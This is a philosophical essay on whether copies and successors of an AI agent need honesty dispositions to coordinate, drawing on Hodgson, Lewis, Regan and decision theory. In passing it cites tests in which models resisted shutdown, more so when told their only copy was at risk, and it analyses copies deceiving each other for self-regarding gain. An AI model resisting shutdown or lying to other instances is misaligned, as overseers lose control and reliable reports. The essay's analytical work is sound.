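# Whether copies and successors of one AI agent need honesty dispositions to coordinate

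## Copies, successors and dispositions to be honest

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, reading files, running other software and deciding what to do next. A company can run a thousand copies of one agent in parallel, and can later use the agent to help build its successor. These agents often have to work together by sharing what they learn. When people cooperate like this, they rely partly on honesty, a tendency to tell the truth even in at least some situations where lying would benefit them. Copies of one agent may not need such a tendency, because they run the same code, may have the same goal, and may be able to inspect one another in ways that people cannot.

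The question is most pressing for a consequentialist agent, one that chooses every action solely by how good it expects the results to be. Such an agent chooses its statements the same way, so it says whatever it expects to have the best results, whether or not it is true.

### What copies have in common

An *instance* is one running process of an AI model, with its own inputs and memory. A *copy* of an instance is another instance that starts from the same code and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). A *successor* is a later version of an agent, built or trained from it by developers or by the agent itself. A successor may be more capable than the earlier agent and may have different goals.

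*Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses David Chalmers's distinction between a model, which is abstract and does not change, and its instances, which change as a conversation goes on. Counting hardware is a poor way to count instances, because successive inputs in one conversation can go to different servers, and one chip can process many conversations at once. So it is better to think of an instance as a process with a memory than as a machine.

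How much two copies have in common at the start depends on what the copy includes. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on telling AI agents apart, lists the options as the weights alone, the weights plus the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), or the entire conversation so far. The new instance remembers the conversation up to the moment of branching only if the copy includes it.

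Copies drift apart after they start. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a framework for populations of small language models that share one set of parameters, traces the drift to sampling, context and history. Language models normally sample their output at random from a probability distribution, so two copies can read the same input and reach different conclusions. Context covers an instance's position in the group, its sub-problem and the messages it receives. History is the memory it builds up. *Divergence* is any difference in memory, beliefs, parameters or goals that arises between copies after they start.

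Communication between instances is worthwhile when one has made a *private observation*, meaning it has seen something the others have not. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that sufficiently similar agents may need little explicit communication, because each can predict what the other will do. Such predictions help copies coordinate their choices, but a copy can't use them to learn what was in a file that only the other has opened.

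### Four explanations of one true report

Suppose two copies, A and B, look after a company's data. A has examined a disk and found it failing. B has not examined it, and must decide whether to spend the night moving data off it. A sends B the true message "the disk is failing".

A may tell B about the disk because A has an *honesty disposition*, a standing tendency to report truthfully even when a lie would serve its goal better. Or A's report may be *instrumental truth-telling*, which means telling the truth only because it serves the speaker's goal in the case at hand. In that case, A tells B only because A wants the data saved and B will save it on learning about the disk.

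A *convention of truthfulness* could also explain the message. This is a shared practice of using signals in their standard meaning, which each party wants to follow as long as the others do. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that he treated conventions as arbitrary, self-perpetuating solutions to recurring coordination problems. In his account of language, according to the encyclopedia, a truthful speaker utters a sentence only if she believes what it means, and a trusting hearer believes what the sentences he hears mean. Each member has a reason to do both if everyone else does. The word "failing" could have meant "sound", but A uses it in the usual sense because B will take it that way.

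Alternatively, B may be able to check what A says. If B can read the disk's error counter, A gains nothing by lying. AI agents can also check each other through *source inspection* (reading another agent's code or parameters to predict what it will do) and *attestation* (technical evidence that a particular program is the one running on a particular machine).

So far the four are indistinguishable. Now suppose that the disk is sound, but A has a job waiting for the machine and will get the machine sooner if B clears the data off. B cannot read the error counter. If A has an honesty disposition, it still says that the disk is sound. If A told the truth only because doing so served its goals, it says that the disk is failing. The convention does not protect B, because following it no longer suits A, and the lie works only because B takes "failing" in its standard meaning. *Game theory, cheap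 talk and post‐truth politics* (Amadae 2018) argues that deception in general depends on conventions that presume truthful use. If B could read the error counter again, the lie would stop working, whatever A's dispositions.

Another change to the example shows how the disposition to be honest differs from the convention. The disk is failing again and A wants the data saved, but B has come to treat A's messages as noise. Neither the convention nor A's goal now gives A any reason to prefer a true report to a false one, but an honest A, if it reports at all, still reports the truth.

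A log of true messages between copies is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Perrault and Wilder have the same worry about cooperation among AI agents, because several mechanisms can produce the same observed behaviour. They propose changing the agents' incentives and information until the rival explanations lead to different predictions, as the changes to the disk case do.

Honesty also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two honest copies can believe the same falsehood and tell it to each other. *Cognitive Cells* compares copies to voltmeters of the same factory model, where averaging the readings of many voltmeters cancels the noise but doesn't reduce the calibration error.

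### Shared goals and self-regarding goals

Whether A has any reason to lie to B depends on what each wants, which can differ even if their code is identical. A *shared goal*, such as "the company's data survives", is about the state of the world and ranks outcomes the same way for every copy. A *self-regarding goal*, such as "my run succeeds", refers to whichever copy holds it, so identical copies can want different outcomes.

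Arbel and colleagues call self-regarding goals "indexical". Someone whose goal is to climb Kilimanjaro doesn't achieve it when a friend reaches the top. Their AI example is an instance of Anthropic's model Claude that controls a legal entity's assets and can authorize others to spend them. If the instance wants users to get help, regardless of which copy provides it, it can copy itself freely and trust the copies with the assets. If it wants to be the one that helps, it should withhold control from its copies, since each would try to take the assets for its own use.

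What an agent means by "itself" can also vary. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that identify with their weights, model family, goal or preferences, all of which can exist in many places at once, from models that identify with the single instance. An agent that takes itself to be its weights could count a copy's success as its own, and then "I succeed" would in effect be a shared goal. There is little evidence about which kind of goal real models have. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said that the machine held their only copy. They read this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, but the added words may simply have made shutdown sound worse.

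Perrault and Wilder distinguish between an agent that cares about its group for the group's sake and one that helps copies because they happen to share its goals. The first should keep cooperating even when a copy's reward is opposed to its own, while the second should stop.

Suppose A and B must each store half of a file on one of two servers. Both halves must go on the same server, but either server will do. In game theory, this is a pure coordination problem, with the same payoffs as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of two friends choosing a restaurant. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

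| | B uses the east server | B uses the west server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A uses the east server | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A uses the west server | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose that each copy cares only about its own run, and that the two draw on one pool of computing time. To cooperate is to keep to a fair share, and to defect is to grab more. This gives the standard Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
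| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 2. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the same game in years of prison: two each if both stay silent, three each if both inform, and, if only one informs, one for the informer and four for the partner. Subtracting each prison term from four gives the payoffs in the table above.

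They add that the players in such a game need not be selfish; they only need to rank the outcomes differently. Arbel and colleagues show how easily this could happen to copies with an example in which one instance is instructed to book its user a flight to Istanbul and another is instructed to book one to Copenhagen. Neither instance is selfish, but they may still conflict over the booking. Conversely, if both copies in the second table cared equally about both runs, each would value an outcome at the sum of the two numbers: 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 if one defects, and 2 if both do. Each copy would then do best by cooperating whatever the other does, so there would be no dilemma.

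Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it is costless, nonbinding and unverifiable. In the server game, "I am using the east server" is cheap talk that B can believe, because A loses if B believes a false message. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A gains two points from B's cooperation whether A cooperates or defects. A therefore wants B to believe "I will cooperate" even when it is false, so the message carries no information. Amadae draws this contrast and extends it to private observations. Two defenders who must match their response to the number of attackers have every reason to report the number correctly, whereas a job candidate with weak skills has a reason to claim strong ones.

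### The case against needing the disposition

These distinctions allow a compact statement of the view that copies can do without honesty.

1. An honesty disposition matters only where a speaker might gain by lying and the hearer cannot check.
2. In every exchange that their coordination depends on, copies and successors of one agent either have no motive to lie to each other or can check what they hear.
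3. So copies and successors do not need an honesty disposition in order to coordinate.

The argument is valid, but premise 2 is a strong claim. It would be false if, in even one important kind of exchange, one agent had a motive to deceive and the other had no way to check. The example of the sound disk with the hidden error counter seems to be such an exchange.

Premise 1 would fail if a hearer could lack a reason to believe a speaker who has no motive to lie. The philosopher D. H. Hodgson's argument about perfect utilitarians, who tell the truth only when doing so has the best consequences, raises that possibility for agents with one shared goal. The other arguments bear on premise 2. Decision theorists have argued that a copy should expect its twin to choose as it does, which might remove the motive to lie even when their goals are self-regarding. Successors with altered goals, and copies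 that have diverged, may still have that motive. The main support for the claim that agents can check each other is *program equilibrium*, a set of programs that read each other's code before acting, where no player gains by submitting a different program. The main objection is that reading the code can leave some things unverified. The behaviour of current language models is evidence about both motives and checking. If premise 2 fails only in some cases, a narrower trait might be enough for those cases, namely *in-group honesty*, an honesty disposition towards copies and successors only.

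Amadae's article contains another objection to premise 1. Lewis and the game theorists hold that truthful signalling follows from aligned interests. Amadae sides instead with the philosopher John Searle, who holds that communicating already involves a commitment to the truth of what one says, so truthfulness is part of communication even when interests align. This objection is probably weaker than it seems. Copies may well need most of their messages to be true for the messages to mean anything, but a convention of truthfulness can ensure that, and a commitment that an agent drops whenever lying would benefit it is not an honesty disposition.

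### Honour as an evolved shortcut

If copies don't need honesty, the fact that people have it needs explaining. Yudkowsky and Soares offer an explanation for the related trait of honour. Keeping one's word builds a reputation, which is useful among people who will deal with each other again. But the benefits arrive late, and natural selection does not easily produce genes that make a person keep deals only when reputation is at stake. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve, so people sometimes keep a promise even when nobody could punish them for breaking it.

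On this account, honour is a shortcut, and an AI could get the same benefits without it. The account compares honour with curiosity. A capable AI will investigate surprising things when that is worth doing, even if it doesn't enjoy murder mysteries as humans do. Likewise, it could keep the deals that are worth keeping without feeling anything about its word. AIs that can read and understand each other's minds could instead make deals only with partners whose reasoning shows that they will deliver.

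Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the evolutionary part is the standard explanation. How far it applies to machines is less clear. A blanket rule could also be easier to instil through training than a finely conditional one, for much the same reason that it was easier to evolve. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would lead to the same shortcut that humans have, but a different shortcut could still produce agents that tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. They grant that weaker AIs may keep deals if their makers train them to talk like honourable people. *Honorable AI* goes much further and rests a plan for avoiding catastrophe on finding an AI that keeps its promises even in extreme situations. The claim that an AI could do without honour may still be true, but it does not show that actual AIs will lack it.

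Their passage is about promises, which differ from reports. Hume held that to promise is to use a form of words that expresses a resolution and exposes the speaker to a penalty for not carrying it out. A speaker can mean a promise sincerely and break it a year later, but a report about the disk is true or false when A sends it, and nothing A does afterwards will change that. In Hodgson's argument, as set out in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*, truth-telling lets people pass on information, while promise-keeping lets them make fixed plans. B verifies a promise by working out what A will decide, which A's code might reveal, but to verify the report B has to find out what A saw or look at the disk.

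## Whether agents with one shared goal can believe each other

If A and B want only that the company's data survives, A gains nothing by deceiving B about the disk. D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that this isn't enough for B to believe what A says. He was criticizing *act-utilitarianism*, the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent has better consequences. He claimed that perfectly rational act-utilitarians who know this about each other would have no reason to tell the truth or to expect it. Copies with a shared goal are in much the same position, whatever the goal is.

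### Hodgson's argument

Hodgson discusses truth-telling alongside promise-keeping. For truth-telling alone, with A and B as the utilitarians, the argument runs as follows.

1. A tells B the truth only when doing so has the best consequences.
2. Telling the truth has better consequences than saying something false only if B expects the truth. Otherwise B won't act on the message.
3. So A has a reason to tell the truth only if A believes that B expects it.
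4. B knows this. So B has a reason to expect the truth only if B believes that A believes that B expects it.
5. These beliefs have nothing to rest on. Until B expects the truth, A has no grounds for thinking that B does, and B knows that A has none.
6. So B doesn't expect the truth, A has no reason to tell it, and B learns nothing from A.

Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, reduces the argument to two conditionals. If an act has greater utility, people expect it, and if people expect it, it has greater utility. To apply either conditional, an agent must already know what the other is supposed to establish. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because further reasoning only adds more layers of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

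MIT OpenCourseWare points out that Hodgson's argument, even if sound, would show that people who want the best consequences should not always live by act-utilitarianism, but not that act-utilitarianism is false. Similarly, if the argument works, an agent that wanted the data saved would have a reason to give its copies an honesty disposition, even where nobody has a motive to lie.

### Two codes and no temptation

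We can model the problem as a game in which the disk is equally likely to be failing or sound. A has seen which it is and B hasn't. A can send "failing" or "sound", and B can move the data or leave it. Moving data off a failing disk, or leaving it on a sound one, is worth 1 to each copy, and a mistake is worth 0.

In the straight code, "failing" stands for a failing disk and "sound" for a sound one. In the inverted code, the meanings are swapped. B can also ignore the messages and always take the same action, which is right half the time. The table shows the average payoff, with one number per cell because A and B always get the same payoff.

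| | B reads messages straight | B reads messages inverted | B ignores messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A uses the straight code | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A uses the inverted code | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A sends the same message whatever it saw | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

As in the server game, A has no incentive to lie. But there are several stable outcomes, in which neither copy can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Both can use the straight code or both can use the inverted code, and either way they get 1. In another stable outcome, A's messages carry no information, B ignores them, and the copies get 1/2. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and it is roughly the outcome Hodgson thinks his utilitarians reach.

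A should use the straight code if it thinks B is even slightly more likely to read messages straight than inverted. Let *s* be the probability, in A's view, that B reads messages straight, and *i* the probability that B reads them inverted. Otherwise, B ignores them. The straight code then has an expected value of *s* + (1 − *s* − *i*)/2, and the inverted code has an expected value of *i* + (1 − *s* − *i*)/2, so the straight code is better by *s* − *i*. B can reason the same way about A.

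Hodgson is right that the payoffs and the copies' rationality don't supply even this slight difference. Swapping the two messages leaves the payoff table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs to the straight code would support the inverted one equally well. A and B have to choose between equilibria, which is a much smaller problem than a general inability to communicate.

Using the inverted code is also not lying. Mueller (2003), in *Can They Say What They Want*, imagines a community whose members always say the opposite of what they believe. He argues that such a community is impossible, using W. V. Quine's principle that an interpreter should look for agreement with the speakers. A better translation removes the "not" from each of their sentences, and then they are as truthful as anyone else. By the same reasoning, A and B in the inverted code are sincere speakers of a slightly odd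 language. Hodgson's utilitarians lack a settled meaning for their words, and sincerity would not give them one.

Mueller also claims that consistent utilitarians can neither promise nor assert anything. He argues that someone who keeps a "promise" only when keeping it is best isn't following the rules of promising, so her words are not a promise, and he thinks the same is true of assertions. The argument works only if there is a systematic range of cases in which the best act breaks the rule. Copies that share a goal should seldom meet such cases when they report to each other, so it's hard to see why B couldn't interpret "failing" as a report.

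### Premises that Hodgson left out

David Lewis replied to Hodgson in "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he objected that Hodgson tacitly limits the utilitarians to the premises stated in the example. In Lewis's own example, as Piper describes it, two act-utilitarians sit in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one, and things go best only if both press the same colour. Lewis adds the premise that each is truthful whenever it is best for the other to have true beliefs. If one then says "I pressed red", the other presses red, so the true message was the best one to send.

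Hodgson's description of his utilitarians is consistent with this premise, so he hasn't proved that they can't communicate. But the description is equally consistent with other premises, such as that everyone uses the inverted code or that everyone ignores everyone else. Lewis shows that such agents can communicate, which is enough to answer Hodgson, but he doesn't show that they will.

In a 1971 Harvard dissertation that Piper discusses, Allan Gibbard replies by considering two act-utilitarians who have agreed to play tennis. Each will go to the courts only if the other is likely enough to turn up. Gibbard adds the supposition that both know whether people in their society have kept such agreements before. He also describes a "teaching effect", in which people in a society that had just openly converted to act-utilitarianism would sometimes keep an agreement to teach others to expect agreements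 to be kept.

### Looking for a reason to favour the truth

Peter Singer and J. L. Mackie tried to find the slight difference between *s* and *i* without adding much to Hodgson's story. Singer observed that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Suppose a question about which bus to take has ten possible answers, and the hearer believes the speaker half the time. A true answer puts the hearer on the right bus half the time. A randomly chosen false answer helps only if the hearer disbelieves it and then guesses correctly among the other nine, which happens one time in eighteen.

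MIT OpenCourseWare objects that some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether there is a late train on Monday evenings, and that adding silly alternatives about the moon being made of cheese doesn't help, because both parties can disregard them. Even with ten buses, there is another difficulty. Singer compares truth with random falsehood, but a systematic code in which each number stands for the next one up would work exactly as well as the truth.

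Singer also asks why anyone would volunteer a remark, say in praise of a film, if the hearer were equally likely to take it as true or false. He thinks it is a little easier to take such a remark as true. If so, the spiral of expectations that Hodgson describes would favour communication, since the speaker would know of this small advantage, the hearer would know that the speaker knew, and so on. The arithmetic above supports him this far, because any excess of *s* over *i* is enough.

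Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, doubts that the spiral gets started. The easiest thing for the hearer to do, he says, is to ignore the remark. He objects in the same way to Mackie's example, in which two people are about to collide on the pavement and one calls out "Go to your left!" Mackie thinks the hearer will obey, since both want only to get past. Regan asks why the hearer shouldn't suppose that the speaker is making a noise because he enjoys the sensation in his throat. Nobody in the actual world would suppose this, because speech is already an established practice.

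Mackie argues more generally that rational people on the same side will choose the actions that lead to the highest utility. This is an appeal to what is obvious, and Regan complains that Mackie never explains how the act-utilitarian principle would lead anyone to choose those actions. The appeal has a more basic problem in the disk game, where two outcomes share the highest payoff and nothing in the payoffs makes one more obvious than the other.

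Singer's remaining suggestion is that people would tell the truth to build up a useful practice. Regan answers this for agreements, which he treats as raising essentially the same problem. He argues that if nobody keeps agreements, keeping one changes nothing, so an act-utilitarian has no reason to do it. Hodgson instead thought that utilitarians might well be justified in forming habits of truth-telling, but that a habit of doing what the principle doesn't recommend is "a partial rejection" of the principle. This matters for copies because such a habit of truth-telling is an honesty disposition.

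### Whether the replies beg the question

Piper thinks that all of these replies assume what Hodgson denies. Singer's examples favour truth-telling because people in the actual world already rely on it. Lewis and Gibbard add a premise that gives both parties a reason to weight one option more heavily, but any such premise would solve the problem, so it is no achievement that theirs does. Piper writes in a later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that a real refutation would have to show that an ideal utilitarian society could establish truth-telling without presupposing truth-telling.

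Piper also denies that the utilitarians have only two options. If neither tennis player has any expectation about what the other will do, each could go to the courts, stay at home, walk the dog, do a headstand, and so on without limit.

Piper is right if a refutation has to derive truth-telling from rationality and the shared goal alone. The symmetry of the disk game shows that no such derivation exists. But Hodgson made the stronger claim that communication would not happen, and agents can do things they have no special reason to do. If A and B have no idea which code to use, each can pick one at random, and the codes will match half the time.

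Suppose both copies can see afterwards whether B did the right thing with the data. If their codes matched, they can keep using them. If not, each picks again at random, and on average they will match on the second attempt. Lewis's account of convention allows for precedents that arise by chance. Piper concedes that a single successful act would set a precedent, and therefore argues that Hodgson should have said no such act could be performed. That claim seems wrong, because the codes can match by luck without anyone expecting them to.

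Piper's point about the number of options still has some force. With ten conditions of the disk and ten meaningless tags to report them with, there are more than three and a half million possible codes. Two copies that chose at random would agree about any given tag only a tenth of the time, so starting a language from nothing is possible but slow.

Regan gives a deeper reason to doubt the argument. Hodgson makes a parallel argument that a utilitarian ruler, whom Regan calls Rex, could never punish anyone. If there is a last occasion for punishment, punishing then deters nobody, so Rex won't do it. Everyone knows this, so punishing on the occasion before would not make anyone expect punishment on the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier occasion. Regan points out that every step assumes that what Rex does on one occasion does not affect what people expect on the next.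 If that is so, punishment is pointless and Rex is right not to punish, but the argument gives no reason to think punishment is useless if expectations can change.

The same reply works for messages. A may have a reason to send accurate messages if B can learn from a run of them, though A would lose nothing by keeping quiet if nothing could change how B treats them. Regan admits he hasn't proved that act-utilitarians can influence one another's expectations. He only asks "Why not?", given that people in general can. It is reasonable to leave the burden of proof with Hodgson, since he claimed an impossibility.

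### Regan's remedy

Regan thinks critics and defenders of act-utilitarianism are each half right. His main example is a game between two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and can't influence each other.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If both push, each has done the best thing available given what the other did. The same is true if neither pushes, though they get 6 instead of 10. Regan calls act-utilitarianism *indeterminate* because both outcomes can satisfy it. He also proves that the best outcome always satisfies it, because if any member could improve matters by acting differently, the group wasn't producing the best outcome. So a shared goal never prevents copies from communicating well, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

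If Whiff and Poof each treat the other's choices as equally likely, pushing has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has an expected value of 3, so both push and they get 10. Regan shows that this is luck. If the outcome in which only Whiff pushes is worth 5 instead of 0, the same method leads Whiff to push and Poof not to, and they get 5. Making an agreement first doesn't settle the matter either, since each should keep it if the other keeps it and break it if the other breaks it.

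Regan's remedy is *co-operative utilitarianism*. Each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best results, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group behaves. Regan credits the economist Roy Harrod with much the same idea. Jonathan Harrison dismissed Harrod's version as either circular or self-contradictory, because whether I am a co-operator seems to depend on whether you are, and vice versa. Regan spends two chapters arguing that the idea is logically coherent.

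Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, sees a similar problem with act-utilitarianism. An agent's options depend on what other people will do, which depends partly on what they think they ought to do. Moral guidance therefore can't just be about how to react to the world as one finds it.

Regan's proposal would help copies most when they are stuck in an inferior practice. Suppose that A and B exchange terse status codes, which are worth 6, and that detailed reports would be worth 10, but only if both copies switch at once. Caring about the goal gives neither a reason to switch alone. Two co-operators who had identified each other would both switch. They would not need an honesty disposition to do so, because the second step requires each agent to play its part in the best plan, and that part could in principle include saying something false.

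The two steps rule out babbling, because a better plan is available. They are less helpful for choosing between the straight and inverted codes, which are equally good plans, so that choice has to depend on something else.

### Copies that already share a language

Before copies of a language model exchange any messages, training on human text has taught each of them that people write "failing" about disks that are failing. Each copy also has reason to think the other learned the same. The same parameters write and read the messages, so a copy's own reading of a word is good evidence of how its reader will take it. This makes *s* much larger than *i*, so the straight code is the best one to use. Copies can therefore have a convention of truthfulness because of their shared goal and common training, without any disposition that overrides the goal.

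This argument would assume what Hodgson denies if it were meant to explain how truth-telling could begin among agents with nothing but reason and a goal. But copies don't need to begin it, because humans already did, and it doesn't matter to A and B that those humans weren't perfect utilitarians.

A defender of Hodgson could reply that humans use words reliably partly because they have habits and scruples, so once everyone knows that the copies follow only the goal, the human record is no longer evidence of what the copies will say. I think the record only has to make the straight code more likely than the inverted one, not show that A has scruples. Either code serves the goal equally well, so the goal gives A no reason to abandon the straight code, which both agents already know.

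An agent that writes itself a reminder on Monday and reads it on Tuesday shares a goal with its later self. Regan observes that the co-ordination problem between Whiff and Poof also arises between Whiff at one time and Whiff at another. If Hodgson's argument worked for A and B, it would also show that a perfectly rational agent could never rely on its own notes. The obvious reply is that the agent knows how it writes. Lewis said there could be premises outside Hodgson's list, and this is one. Copies know nearly the same thing about each other.

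When the copies' expectations are weaker, a small addition to the goal would be enough. Regan considers supplementing act-utilitarianism with principles that steer people towards better outcomes and never require anything act-utilitarianism forbids. He doesn't think this can repair the theory in general. For the disk game, though, it is enough to add a rule that the copies send the message that is true in the common language when the goal gives no reason to prefer one message to another.

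Suppose that A follows this rule and has no idea how B will read its message. The goal then gives A no reason to prefer one message over another, so A tells the truth. B can work this out and should therefore believe the message. A can predict that B will believe it, so A now also has a reason to tell the truth because doing so serves the goal. The rule could fail if sending a message used up resources, because A would then send nothing if it expected the message to achieve nothing.

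This tie-breaking rule is weaker than an honesty disposition. It keeps A truthful when B treats the messages as noise, provided that sending them doesn't set back A's goal, but A will still lie whenever a lie would serve that goal better. An agent that follows the rule therefore never sacrifices any of its goal, so Hodgson's complaint about habits doesn't apply.

Piper points out that a speaker may lie out of benevolence, thinking the hearer will be better off deceived. Copies with one shared goal could have a similar motive if their beliefs differed, so that A expected B to do the wrong thing if told the truth. A would then no longer expect the messages to serve the goal equally well, and the rule would not protect B.

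## What copies can infer from running the same code

Because copies run the same program, they know something about each other that Hodgson's utilitarians didn't. A program computes a *function*, a rule that gives an output for every possible input. For an agent built on a language model, the input is everything that affects what it does next, including its instructions, the conversation so far, its stored memory and the random numbers it uses for sampling. A copy can infer from the shared code which function its sibling computes, but not what input the sibling has received.

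### The same function on different inputs

Suppose A and B are copies of one agent, each steering a robot through a building in search of a leak. A takes the east room and B takes the west room. A can ask what it would do in B's place, and so predict that B would shut off the water if it found a burst pipe, call a plumber if it found a damp wall and move on if it found nothing. But A can't work out from this what B found, because it could have made the same predictions before B opened the door. If the west room could hold any of eight equally likely things, A needs three bits of information from B to know which one is there, however much code they share.

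*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares agents that compute the same function to calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will almost certainly show 7336 for the same sum. But studying one calculator can't reveal which sum someone has typed into the other.

Shared code helps A interpret what B does. If the water goes off, A can infer that B found a burst pipe, since nothing else would have made A shut it off. A can interpret B's messages the same way, by working out what it would have had to see to send them. If the code swaps the reports for a burst pipe and a damp wall, A can undo the swap, but if it reports "nothing here" for both a damp wall and an empty room, A can't tell which B found. A copy that knows when it would lie is therefore hard to mislead, but it can't recover information that the lies leave out. It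 also has to know the rest of B's input, because an instruction that only B has read could change what B's messages mean.

### When copies are too alike

Running the same code helps in the server game, where both halves of a file have to go to the same place. Deterministic copies always give the same output for the same input, so two copies with the same input will pick the same server. But if A and B are still in the corridor and have to choose different rooms, they will choose the same room every time if their inputs are identical.

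Talking doesn't keep the two copies in the corridor from colliding, because both say "I'll take the east room", hear the same from the other, and react in the same way. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the general result, which goes back to work by Dana Angluin in 1980. If deterministic processes in symmetrical positions start in the same state, they can stay in the same state forever, because in each round they send and receive the same messages and move to the same new state. The two copies can therefore be honest about their plans and still collide.

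The copies can solve the problem by choosing at random. If each copy flips its own fair coin to choose a room, they choose different rooms half the time. If they flip again after each collision, they need two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still colliding after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

Copies that flip coins to choose different options need the coins to be independent. Wolfgang Schwarz's *A puzzle for causal decision theory* describes a game in which two players get 2 each if they choose different options, 0 each if both choose the first option and 1 each if both choose the second. Independent fair coins would give them 1.25 each on average. But Schwarz's players are perfect duplicates in a deterministic universe, and a commenter on his post pointed out that their coins would always land the same way. Two copies that start a random-number generator from the same seed have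 the same problem. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) studies larger groups in which some members share a source of randomness. When every member can communicate with every other, whether they can single out one leader depends only on the greatest common divisor of the sizes of the sets of members that share a source.

A label removes the problem. If one copy starts with the instruction "you are copy 1" and the other with "you are copy 2", the same function can send them to different rooms. Even a difference in timing can be enough. *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks* (2020) investigates when identical devices can choose a leader using only differences in when they wake up.

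The copies still have to agree on which label goes with which room. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out an algorithm that could do this. Before looking at its input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every *policy*, meaning every complete rule for turning inputs into outputs. It picks the best policy and only then applies it to the input it has received. With two labels and two rooms there are four policies:

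| Copy 1 goes to | Copy 2 goes to | Value to each copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| East | East | 0 |
| East | West | 1 |
| West | East | 1 |
| West | West | 0 |

Two policies tie for best, but the copies can break the tie with any fixed rule in their shared code, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. Since the calculation doesn't depend on the input, both get the same answer without exchanging a message. They could use the same method to choose between the straight and inverted codes for reporting on a disk, a choice that Regan's co-operative utilitarianism left undecided.

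### Lying to a twin

Suppose A and B no longer want the same thing, and each cares only about its own run. Each has to find an object and has a clue to where the other's object is. They send each other one clue at the same moment and can't check what they receive. A true clue gives the receiver 2 points. A false clue gives the receiver nothing and the sender 1 point, because a copy that searches in the wrong place leaves more computing time free. This is the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, where sending a true clue is cooperation and sending a false one is defection.

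| | B sends a true clue | B sends a false clue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sends a true clue | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A sends a false clue | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it would cause. A's clue has no effect on B's clue, so A should lie for the extra point. B reasons the same way, and they get 1 point each. The table assumes that the copies act on whatever clue they get. Copies that could decide whether to believe a clue would foresee the lies and ignore them, which leads back to babbling.

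Douglas Hofstadter rejected this reasoning in 1985, in a passage that the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* quotes. He argued that if logic forces one rational player to defect, it forces the others to defect for the same reasons, so either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and mutual cooperation is the better outcome. He called players *superrational* if they take into account that the others all reason this way, and superrational copies would send each other true clues.

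*Evidential decision theory* leads to the same choice for a different reason. Under this theory, an agent judges an action by the outcome it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. If A tells the truth, that is evidence that B is telling the truth too. Let *q* be the probability that B does whatever A does. Telling the truth is then worth 2*q* to A, and lying is worth 2(1 − *q*) + 1, so A should tell the truth if *q* is above 3/4. For exact copies with the same input, *q* is 1, so telling the truth is worth 2 and lying is worth 1.

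Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, *functional decision theory*. The agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results, given that the same output will appear wherever something computes that function. A prefers the world in which the function produces "tell the truth" and both copies do so to the world in which it produces "lie" and both copies lie. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) extends this to agents whose decisions are only 80% correlated. With the payoffs above, telling the truth is then worth 1.6 and lying 1.4, so the twins still tell the truth. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows that agents that aren't exact copies could also cooperate on the basis of a measured similarity.

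### Problems with each theory

The obvious complaint about causal decision theory is that its followers get 1 point when they could have had 2. The usual defence, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss for a related problem, is that some situations reward irrationality. A is a point better off for having lied, whatever B has done. But this defence relies on lying being better in every case, and in Schwarz's game neither option is. Schwarz thinks the duplicates should choose the second option and get 1 each. Yet whichever option A expects B to choose, the other has better consequences, so causal decision theory seems to give A no stable advice.

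Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent that follows causal decision theory should, given the chance, stop following it in future dilemmas of this kind. If such an agent changes its code before it is copied, the change affects how both copies behave. So an agent that cares only about its own run, and expects the exchange of clues, has an ordinary causal reason to make itself honest towards its copies before the copying, but neither copy has such a reason afterwards.

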